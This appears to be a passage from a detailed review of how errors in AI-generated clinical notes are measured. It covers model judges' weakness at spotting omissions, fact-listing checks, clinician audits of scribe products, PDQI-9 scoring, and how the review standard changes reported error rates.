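Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in a clinic, which never has a perfect copy of the note for comparison. The last two columns show the results when a judge gets a single note and has to decide whether to flag it. The yes/no judges that looked for missing content flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of the clean ones. The scoring judges flagged fewer notes, and flagged flawed notes about as rarely as clean ones.

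Model judges probably have more trouble catching omissions than added or altered facts because an omission leaves no sentence in the note to check against the transcript. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models found insertions easily but did far worse on deletions. Humans may not share this weakness, since physicians in a separate study of drafted messages caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates.

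A check on other data supports the good result for false statements. MEDEC, which Ben Abacha and colleagues published in 2025, is a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. Each text has at most one error, always a wrong statement in place of a right one. Fox and colleagues ran their best ordinary judge on 300 of these texts, and it found 51% of the errors while flagging 10% of the error-free texts. MEDEC has no transcripts to check against, so the judge had to notice that a statement was medically wrong, which is a somewhat different task. It also contains no omissions, so it cannot be used to check the finding about them.

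The researchers repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model. The gap remained, with scores of 0.95 to 0.96 for added or altered facts and 0.55 to 0.68 for omissions. But the better design caught about 20% of the notes with omissions while flagging 1% to 4% of the clean ones, which no GPT judge of this type achieved. The Gemini model could not run with its reasoning off, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning.

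### Remedies that mostly changed how often judges complained

Each of three changes raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average. The changes were asking the model to look for missing content, asking it for a score instead of a yes or no, and asking it eight times.

The wording of the instructions mattered little too. The instructions for Composo's own judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it lowered paired discrimination slightly, from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the figure to 0.556, and the judge then flagged 26% of the notes with an omission and 12% of the clean ones. This was the only wording change that helped the judge find more omissions without raising more false alarms, but the judge was still close to guessing.

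The team also tried GEPA, a program in which a language model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's instructions. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. A rewritten prompt for the best ordinary judge gained almost nothing on the new consultations.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, judging whether chatbot answers to patients were complete. The Johns Hopkins University researchers tested three models with instructions ranging from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. They used 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, which clinicians had marked for omissions, and 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

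The judges' AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen complete answer scores better than a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Guessing gives 0.5, as it does in paired discrimination, but AUC compares unrelated answers rather than two versions of the same one. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to review at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would save them almost no work.

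Adding examples to the instructions mainly made the judges more likely to call an answer incomplete. On HealthBench, the share of incomplete answers that one judge caught rose from 4% to 47%, but its AUC, which measures how well it separates incomplete answers from complete ones, rose only from 0.53 to 0.63. For most judges, AUC barely changed.

Judges could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only about a quarter of cases and entirely different ones in 30%. For one question about lifting weights in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge listed different omissions: advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A program that rewrote the answer based on the judge's feedback would have left out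 the clinician's warning.

This evidence has weaknesses. For HealthBench, the "clinician" verdict came from GPT-4.1, which checked a stored answer against physicians' criteria, and the researchers counted any answer that met fewer than 75% of the criteria as incomplete. GPT-5 Mini decided whether a judge and a clinician had given the same reason. The judges were also fairly weak by late 2026 standards; the strongest was GPT-5 Mini. The result on the clinicians' own labels, where no judge exceeded 0.56, is harder to dismiss.

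### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a list of facts to look up. For Anna's consultation, the judge would check separately whether the note records the penicillin allergy, the new dose of losartan and the advice to return if she becomes breathless.

Their first working method is a pipeline that makes several calls to a language model:

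1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model checks whether each fact is in the note, and looks again for any that seem to be missing.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The last step, turning the answers into a verdict on the note, matters as much as the list of facts. On a subset of notes from 47 consultations, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. Using a threshold on the share of facts that the note contains caught 7.6%, with the same answers and the same rate of false alarms. One missing fact among 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

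The researchers also tested how much of the improvement came from the list alone. On that subset, an ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57. Adding the list of facts to its instructions raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The second method uses a single prompt that GEPA generated in an earlier search. The prompt tells the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It had performed badly because the search ran with reasoning turned off, which left the model no room to follow these instructions. With reasoning on, the judge gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the team could flag any note that scored below 10. An ordinary judge with the same amount of reasoning did equally well on paired discrimination, but the researchers did not test whether it also gave clean notes a 10.

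On the full benchmark, the pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones, at $0.45 per note. The single prompt caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, at $0.046 per note. Both did better on critical omissions, with the pipeline catching 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The pipeline costs about ten times as much, but it identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt produces only a score.

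Both methods fail when the removed fact still appears in full elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of the 57 such cases and the single prompt caught 4. These omissions can still matter, because in 90% of the cases the fact was under a different heading, and a doctor who checks Anna's list of medicines may not read the Assessment to find out that she was taking ramipril. The pipeline is also poor at spotting added or altered facts, with a paired discrimination of 0.66, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any real fact. It needs to be used alongside an ordinary judge.

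One objection is that the pipeline resembles the way the team built the benchmark, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler fact-checking recipe, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, did about as well on paired discrimination. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which had given which verdict. The physician sided with the pipeline every time, but was one of the study's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

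Other researchers have had mixed results with checks of this kind. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of language models can replicate physicians' judgement about whether summaries contain particular facts. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), models and one clinician answered the same 46 questions about each of 50 hospital discharge summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most closely with the clinician, with a kappa of 0.50, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.42. Some of the disagreement may be the clinician's own error, since there was only one, but a fixed list of questions does not guarantee reliable answers.

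### What this means for 1,000 notes

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes and 15.4% have an omission, the share that Fox and colleagues' companion study found in notes from three commercial scribes. Then 154 notes have an omission and 846 don't. The first three rows below use the detection and false-alarm rates from the benchmark, and the last three use rates from a separate test on 261 of the commercial scribes' notes.

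| Checker | Rates from | Omission notes caught | Omission notes missed | Other notes flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | Benchmark | 13 | 141 | 55 | 19% |
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 38 | 116 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt | Benchmark | 57 | 97 | 52 | 52% |
| Pipeline, same rule | Commercial notes | 80 | 74 | 190 | 30% |
| Single prompt, same rule | Commercial notes | 131 | 23 | 374 | 26% |
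| Single prompt, new threshold | Commercial notes | 50 | 104 | 44 | 53% |

On the benchmark's figures, the pipeline is clearly more useful than an ordinary judge. A clinician who checked the 61 notes it flagged would find a real omission in more than half of them. But 116 of the 939 unflagged notes would also have an omission, so a note that passes the check still has about a 12% chance of one, down only slightly from 15.4% before the check.

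The same thresholds produced many more false alarms on notes from real products. The pipeline's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%, and the single prompt's from 6.2% to 44.2%. The benchmark's clean notes contain every fact on the list, but ordinary notes leave out many things, and the pipeline marked about twice as many facts per note as missing. Some of the alarms counted as false may be real omissions that the companion study had not counted.

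After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the commercial notes, it caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They did not reset the pipeline's threshold, so they have not demonstrated a rule for using it on real notes with a tolerable number of false alarms. A clinic using either method would first have to set the threshold on its own notes, which requires clinicians to label some of them.

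One encouraging result was that the pipeline named the same missing fact as the companion study in 34 of the 45 commercial notes it correctly flagged. This figure is approximate because the comparison relied on matching words.

### Setting thresholds locally

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, Stanford and Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a system built around this need for local thresholds. The system puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. A source sentence gets a blue flag only if its scores for importance and for absence from the summary both pass their thresholds.

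A hospital chooses how much risk it will accept, and CARE uses labelled examples to find thresholds that meet that target with the least text to review. In the main tests, the target was to leave no more than 15% of a document's true omissions unflagged on average, with 95% confidence. This takes at least 19 labelled documents, and adding more reduces the amount of text to review. The guarantee covers the average over similar documents, so a larger share of omissions may go unflagged in any one summary, and a new kind of note would need new thresholds.

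On ACI-Bench conversations, the blue flags caught 89% of the omissions but covered 29% of the transcript, about 15 sentences per visit. By the study's labels, roughly one in three flagged sentences was a true omission. For private hospital discharge summaries, which condense many notes, the blue flags covered 66% of the source, or about 236 sentences, so a clinician might as well read the whole record. The red flags required much less reading, covering 8% to 24% of the summary sentences across the five datasets.

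CARE's omission results look much better than Fox and colleagues', but the two studies measured different things. CARE flags single sentences for a clinician to inspect, and each summary had many omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether a judge would flag a whole note with one planted omission. CARE also measured success against labels from GPT-5. These labels agreed with clinicians nearly as well as clinicians agreed with each other, but GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model from the same family, did the scoring and may share some of GPT-5's mistakes.

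In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it. The share rose to 79.0% when the researchers also counted the omissions CARE had flagged. Reviews with CARE took no longer than those without it.

Deciding which facts matter is still the hard part, and *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model for this instead of the judge. The Stanford team trained that model on 5,000 past hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would have covered in the summary. For a new summary, it picks the 100 most important sentences in the record, and a language model checks only whether the summary covers each of them. This costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, regardless of the record's length.

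Two clinicians then reviewed the ten omissions that each system flagged most strongly in each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not know which system had flagged each omission. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten, compared with 3.3 for a version that used GPT-5 Mini to judge importance. The count is generous because only one clinician had to agree, and because of the limit of ten, the review did not measure how many omissions either system missed. OmitEHR also learns from what doctors wrote in the past, so it is likely to miss what they habitually left out.

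## Clinicians' audits of generated notes

Researchers usually check automatic graders against clinicians' judgments, which come from audits. In an audit, clinicians read a generated text beside its source, mark and classify each error, and often rate how much harm it could do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because the models and material differ, and partly because studies count different things. One team reports the share of sentences with an error, another the share of notes, and another the share of facts on a prepared list.

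### Fifty doctors and 12,999 sentences

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported a hallucination rate of 1.47%. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts in batches of 25, changing the instructions or the procedure between batches. Nearly all the transcripts were of mock consultations from PriMock57. The 18 batches gave 450 notes of about 29 sentences each.

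After training, fifty doctors checked the notes and were paid £5 a note. Two doctors reviewed each note and marked a sentence as a hallucination if they found no evidence for it in the transcript. They marked an omission if a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript was missing from the note. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

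| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an individual hallucination is much more likely to be major than an omission. But there were so many more omissions that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

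The 3.45% omission rate is also low partly because its denominator includes greetings and small talk that no note should contain. If only a third to a half of the sentences belonged in the note, as in the visits that Yim and colleagues compared, the model left out 7% to 10% of the relevant sentences.

Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, which contradict something established in the consultation. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the Plan section, where colleagues look for instructions.

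The batches also show how much the instructions matter. An early prompt told the model that every decision was life or death. A later one removed that line and added a SOAP template and specific rules, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10, minor omissions from 114 to 74, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In another series, the model filled in a structured form for records software, and better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to zero.

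Major errors increased when the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. The batch had 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for the early prompt. Listing facts first helped Fox and colleagues' judges find omissions, but it added a step in which this older model could lose or distort information before writing the note.

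The team compared prompts on the same consultations and did not test the best-performing prompts on new ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from luck or from prompts being tuned to those consultations, and a fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 could easily be chance.

The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad procedures, so it does not describe any one system. The abandoned fact-listing batch produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and without it the rate would be about 1.1%. Clinicians wrote one of the 18 batches themselves, and another began from deliberately faulty notes.

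All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts, and they conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of humans. Their evidence is an earlier study that found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions per clinician-written note. Notes from the two best prompts averaged 3.4 and 2.2 omissions, but different reviewers counted them. The researchers' own batch of clinician-written notes is a fairer comparison because it went through the same audit as the model's notes. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

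### Summaries of emergency visits

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries. They drew 100 adult visits at random from emergency department records at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each condensed the doctor's note from the visit, typically about 800 words, into a discharge summary. GPT-4's summaries were typically about 235 words.

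Two doctors training in emergency medicine compared each summary with the note, and a senior physician ruled on the disagreements they could not settle. They divided false statements into inaccuracies, which misreport something the note states correctly, and hallucinations, which have no counterpart in the note.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
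| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

Part of the 42% comes from how the test was set up. The hospital had used software to blank out identifying details, and it sometimes removed clinical words too. GPT-4 filled in these gaps in 15 of its 48 hallucinations. Another 24 concerned follow-up, such as advice on when to return. Much of this advice suited the diagnosis, but the doctor had not written it down. If these two groups are not counted, 47% of the summaries had no error.

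Only the first group should be set aside, because a hospital's own system would read the full note and the gaps would not exist. But in 11 cases GPT-4 reported specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and a family doctor who read the summary might assume that a rheumatologist was already dealing with the problem.

A senior physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. In the worst, GPT-4 filled in a blanked-out passage with a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, but the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions, and in one of them GPT-4 left out that staff had called an emergency stroke team.

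The reviewers' first verdicts on omissions matched 91.9% of the time, but this overstates their agreement. Each summary had ten sections to check, and most sections had no omissions. If the researchers counted agreement by section, as their figures suggest, two reviewers who each flagged about 6% of sections at random would agree on about 88% of them. The actual reviewers' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.3.

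### Why 1.47% and 42% are closer than they look

If each sentence of a note has probability p of being a hallucination, and errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that a note of n sentences has at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance (1 − 0.9853³⁰) of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Asgari and colleagues' low rate per sentence is therefore of the same order as the emergency study's high rate per summary.

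The counts per summary can also be converted to a rate per sentence. A 235-word summary has roughly 15 sentences, so 48 hallucinations in 100 summaries come to about 3% of sentences, or 2% if the blanked-out details are excluded. This conversion reduces the gap from almost thirtyfold to less than twofold, and differences in texts, reviewers and definitions could account for the rest.

The formula gives a worse result for omissions. With an omission rate of 3.45% per transcript sentence and 110 sentences per transcript, about 98% of notes would leave out something the doctors considered relevant, and about 47% would have a major omission.

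But errors are not independent. A muddled consultation or a poor prompt tends to produce several at once, so the same number of errors affects fewer notes. Asgari and colleagues' 191 hallucinations would affect 42% of the 450 notes if each fell in a different note, but only 14% if they always came in threes. The fact-listing batch, which had 54 hallucinations and only 25 notes, shows some clustering. Even if each hallucination in the other batches fell in a different note, at most 36% of the 450 notes could contain one. If the errors were scattered at random within each batch, the share would be about 31%.

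Errors were concentrated in some drafts in Biro and colleagues' audit of two commercial scribes. The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, an average of 2.9 each. If errors fell at random, only two or three drafts would have none, but 13 had none and the other 31 averaged about four each.

If a scribe's errors are concentrated in a few drafts, the doctor who signs the notes will see many clean drafts in a row and may check less carefully by the time a bad one arrives. This clustering also makes the evidence weaker than the count of 12,999 sentences suggests, because those sentences come from at most about 80 different consultations, most of which the team used repeatedly.

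### What commercial scribes leave out

Omissions were the most common error in every audit of scribe products described here, though by very different margins. In Biro and colleagues' test, they made up 83% of one product's 66 errors and 54% of the other's 61. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and a quarter of the second's, so a clinic that switched from one to the other would have to look for different faults.

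In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) compared four commercial scribes and a free one. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they played recordings of 14 simulated visits on a laptop in a quiet room, with a phone running each scribe about a foot away. Clinical experts had listed the key facts that each note should contain. On average, 26.3% of these facts were wrong or missing in the notes, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Two clinicians rated the potential harm of each error, and raters scored the notes on the PDQI-9, a quality scale with a maximum of 45.

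| Platform | Key facts wrong or missing | Errors per note that could cause moderate or severe harm | PDQI-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 1.9 | 38.4 |
| C | 22.1% | 1.4 | 39.4 |
| D | 23.3% | 3.0 | 35.5 |
| E (free) | 46.1% | 6.2 | 32.3 |

Only 35.8% of the facts were recorded correctly by all five platforms, but just 4.3% were missed or recorded incorrectly by all five. Nearly every fact was recorded correctly by at least one platform, so most failures had little to do with facts being impossible to hear or hard to understand.

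The test also separated transcription errors from drafting errors. The four platforms that produced transcripts made about 14 significant transcription errors per visit, and roughly one in five reached the note. The language model apparently corrected or ignored the rest, but many medication errors began as misheard drug names.

The most dangerous error was in the free platform's note on a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor had said the patient would be admitted at once and start an intravenous antibiotic. According to the note, the doctor would consider admission, and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. Two platforms left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

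The same Oregon group had earlier tested ChatGPT-4 on these 14 visits. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave the model professional transcripts with a one-line request for a SOAP note, and ran each visit three times. The notes averaged 23.6 errors, 86% of them omissions, and longer transcripts led to worse notes. Only 53% of the key facts were correct in all three runs, so a doctor could not learn where this model tended to fail. The model and the bare prompt are now outdated, but few later audits have run the same visit more than once to check whether a product's notes are consistent.

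Omissions were the main type of error in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven products on eight recorded consultations and had doctors weight each error by severity. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* also found omissions by all six products it compared for primary care, though the researchers rated every product's notes good or excellent.

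Omissions dominate partly because there are so many chances to make them. In Asgari and colleagues' study, a transcript had about 110 sentences from which something could be omitted, while a note had only 29 in which something could be invented. A list of required facts also draws reviewers' attention to what is missing. Omissions made up only about half of GPT-4's errors in the emergency summaries, which were written from notes in which a doctor had already selected the important facts.

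All of these scribe audits used scripts, actors or recordings. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors to judge drafts of their own visits instead. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis used one scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a short form on 356 of them:

| Problem in the draft | Share of the 356 notes |
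|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Real information that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Possible bias against a group of patients | 1.1% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm | 5.3% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problem worth recording. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the plan, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the unaudited drafts were similar, the two-month pilot produced about 400 drafts with a serious error before the doctors corrected them.

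These rates are much lower than those from the simulations. The doctors knew their patients and counted only omissions they cared about, so they would have ignored many of the trivial gaps that a stricter reviewer records. They may also have missed important omissions, because they had no transcript to consult and usually did the review about four hours after the visit. The doctors were volunteers who chose which notes to review, and most reviewed fewer than the 20 requested.

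The products have changed since these audits, but Fox and colleagues still found a verified error in 31% of notes from three commercial scribes. They used models to review the notes, most of which were written in August 2026.

### Scoring the whole note with the PDQI-9

Many studies rate the whole note instead of counting errors. The usual scale is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), from which the PDSQI-9 was adapted. Reviewers give a note 1 to 5 points for each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. Totals run from 9 to 45. Kernberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which a score of 26.2 corresponded to "terrible or bad" and 36.6 to "good or excellent". The ChatGPT-4 notes in their own study averaged 29.7.

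Only one of the nine items concerns accuracy, so a dangerous error may barely change the total score, as with MedHELM's ratings. In Anderson and colleagues' test, scores followed errors only loosely. Platform E scored 32.3, nearer to "good" than to "bad", although almost half of the key facts were wrong or missing. Platform A made the fewest errors but scored lower than B, C and D.

Reviewers also disagree about the scores. According to Fox and colleagues, Walker and colleagues (2017) had reviewers rate 220 emergency-department notes twice and found a correlation of 0.07 between the two ratings, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. One reviewer's score was therefore almost no help in predicting the other's. This may be partly because the notes were similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank consistently, but most comparisons between good scribes have the same problem.

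By the standard formula, averaging the ratings of 30 reviewers would give a reliability of about 0.69 even if a single reviewer's was 0.07. This makes a large blinded comparison by Reddy and colleagues (2026) more persuasive than the scale's record would suggest. According to Fox and colleagues, 11 scribe products and 18 people wrote notes on the same five standard primary-care cases, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written each one. The AI notes scored lower than the human ones on every quality in a modified PDQI-9, though the result depends on only five cases.

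*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a smaller 2026 evaluation in hospital outpatient clinics, compared 18 clinicians' notes with an AI scribe's notes for the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall, at 37.06 against 34.6 on what the researchers treated as a 40-point scale. Their largest leads were on organisation (0.78 points) and thoroughness (0.61), and they scored slightly lower on accuracy.

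Eighteen pairs are too few to outweigh Reddy and colleagues' result, but the two results need not conflict. The outpatient clinicians wrote their notes during ordinary work, while people writing up a standard case for a study probably take more care. A scribe's notes may therefore be worse than a careful person's but tidier than a busy clinician's.

### Clinicians' own notes under the same audit

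Clinicians make mistakes too, so a model's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at UCSF. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from all the notes made during the stay. Twenty-two senior physicians then reviewed it and the version the patient's doctor had written, without knowing which was which. Two of them checked each narrative for errors against the full set of notes, rather than treating the doctor's version as correct.

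| Errors per narrative | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, and most of the difference was omissions. The difference in hallucinations was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, since a doctor can learn things at the bedside that nobody writes in the notes, and the reviewers could not have verified them.

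The reviewers rated the model's and the physicians' narratives almost equally for overall quality, at 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5. The model's narratives were more concise but less complete. A typical error was equally dangerous in both sets, and the model made six errors that could cause permanent harm, compared with the physicians' five. But when the reviewers judged each narrative as a whole, they gave the model's a higher score for potential harm, 0.84 out of 7 compared with 0.36, perhaps because they contained more errors.

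A larger Dutch study found much the same pattern in a tool built into a hospital's record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025, again without knowing the source. The model's summaries were less complete, about as correct and more concise. The typical total score was 14 out of 15 for both. However, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright. The total scores don't show this difference because a model can gain as many points for brevity as it loses for omissions.

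A comparison by Palm and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, shows why an audit needs human notes for comparison. The researchers, who worked for a scribe company, asked reviewers a yes-or-no question about whether the scribe's and physicians' notes on the same visits contained hallucinations. The reviewers found them in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

Few physicians invent facts in a fifth of their notes, so many of the flagged statements probably described something the doctor saw or already knew but nobody said aloud, like Anna's ankles or much of what the therapists wrote in Hossain and colleagues' study. The comparison with physicians' notes leaves the 11-point difference as the main evidence against the scribe, rather than the 31%, which a reader would otherwise take to mean that the scribe made things up in nearly a third of visits. Even the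 difference is uncertain, since a scribe that works only from the conversation has no basis for recording what the doctor saw.

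## How the review standard changes the error rate

The rates that Palm and colleagues reported probably depended on how broadly their reviewers defined a hallucination. Every audit has a review standard, a rule that tells reviewers which errors to record. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues measured the effect of this standard. They audited notes from three commercial scribes, then had a model re-review some of the same suspected errors under a more lenient standard for what counts as an error. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%.

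### How the audit counted errors

The team ran the same 142 consultations through the three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. They took 57 consultations from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench, and wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribe A received the transcripts and wrote two notes for each, in different templates. Scribes B and C listened to recordings and wrote one. This produced 565 notes, which the team checked in four steps:

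1. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one known type of mistake, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The team kept the 5,898 that the model had rated as being of high or medium importance.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each of these with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so. Both models rejected 4,663 and both upheld 423.
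4. GPT-5.4 decided the other 812 and upheld 195.

That left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes often reported the same mistake, so the team estimates that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

The count misses any error that none of the twelve passes proposed, and nobody reviewed the 7,780 suspected errors that the importance filter removed. The team also ran the process only once, so they don't know how much the total would change on a second run.

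To test for false alarms, a physician on the team reviewed 21 of the 618 findings and upheld 20. An independent clinician then upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Each sample is small enough that the true precision could be as low as about 77%.

All the consultations were acted or written. In 30 of its own scenarios, the team had planted details that scribes often mishandle, but this did not raise the overall error rate. The scribes made errors in 18% of the notes from those scenarios, compared with 43% for PriMock57 and 28% for ACI-Bench.

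### What the scribes got wrong

A clustering program sorted most of the findings into 17 groups. These are the five largest and two smaller ones:

| Group | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | The doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
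| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice without the diagnosis |
| Invented date | 44 | 17 | The pain "started yesterday", and the note had it "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026" |
| Physical examination during a telephone call | 42 | 10 | The doctor said an examination was impossible, and the note described a rash under physical examination |
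| Planned test that the note presents as done | 32 | 11 | The clinic still had to arrange an ECG, a heart tracing, and the note said it had taken place |
| Withdrawn treatment that the note presents as given | 11 | 1 | The doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately took it back, and the note said "Thumb spica applied" |

Some notes left out an allergy that the patient had mentioned. Scribe B made the opposite error in a consultation about chest pain, recording an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Aspirin is an early treatment for a heart attack, so this error could lead a doctor to withhold it.

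If a note records an examination that never happened, the error is hard to spot later, because other clinicians treat the Objective section as what a doctor saw. A test wrongly recorded as done is also risky, because a colleague may assume that somebody has looked at the result, and nobody will book the test.

All the missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, under both of its templates, which suggests a fault in how that product lays out its notes. The splint findings came from one consultation and represent about two distinct errors, so they show that a scribe can make such errors but not how often.

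### Scribes without a patient record

The products received only the consultation, with no patient record giving name, sex or medical history, and no appointment date beyond what their own software supplied. This let the team run identical consultations through competing products without using any real patient's data. But some clinics connect the scribe to their records system, which can fill in the name and sex before the visit starts.

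The test itself also partly caused the invented dates. The scribes apparently worked out "yesterday" from the day the team ran the recording. In a clinic, that would usually give the right date.

Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the error rate without these two groups. Excluding the invented names and sexes lowered it from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding the invented dates as well lowered it to 24.8%. Of the 177 notes with errors, 37 had only these kinds of error.

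The 24.8% does not predict how a scribe connected to the patient record would perform. The record might also prevent other errors, such as a wrong list of medicines, but it could cause new ones if the scribe had to choose between an old record and what the patient said that day. The scribe would probably still tend to guess when information was missing, as it did when it invented names instead of leaving them blank.

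The recalculation also changed which product had the highest error rate. With the two groups included, Scribe C had errors in 42.3% of its notes and Scribe B in 40.4%. Without them, the rates were 30.3% for Scribe C and 31.9% for Scribe B. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. Scribe A had the lowest rate in both calculations, but it worked from a finished transcript rather than audio.

The audit is a poor guide to choosing between products for other reasons too. Fox and colleagues do not name the products and had no version numbers for them. They collected most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June, and scribe companies update their software continually. A clinic therefore cannot tell whether its own scribe is one of the three, or whether a later update fixed these errors.

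### The same suspected errors under two instructions

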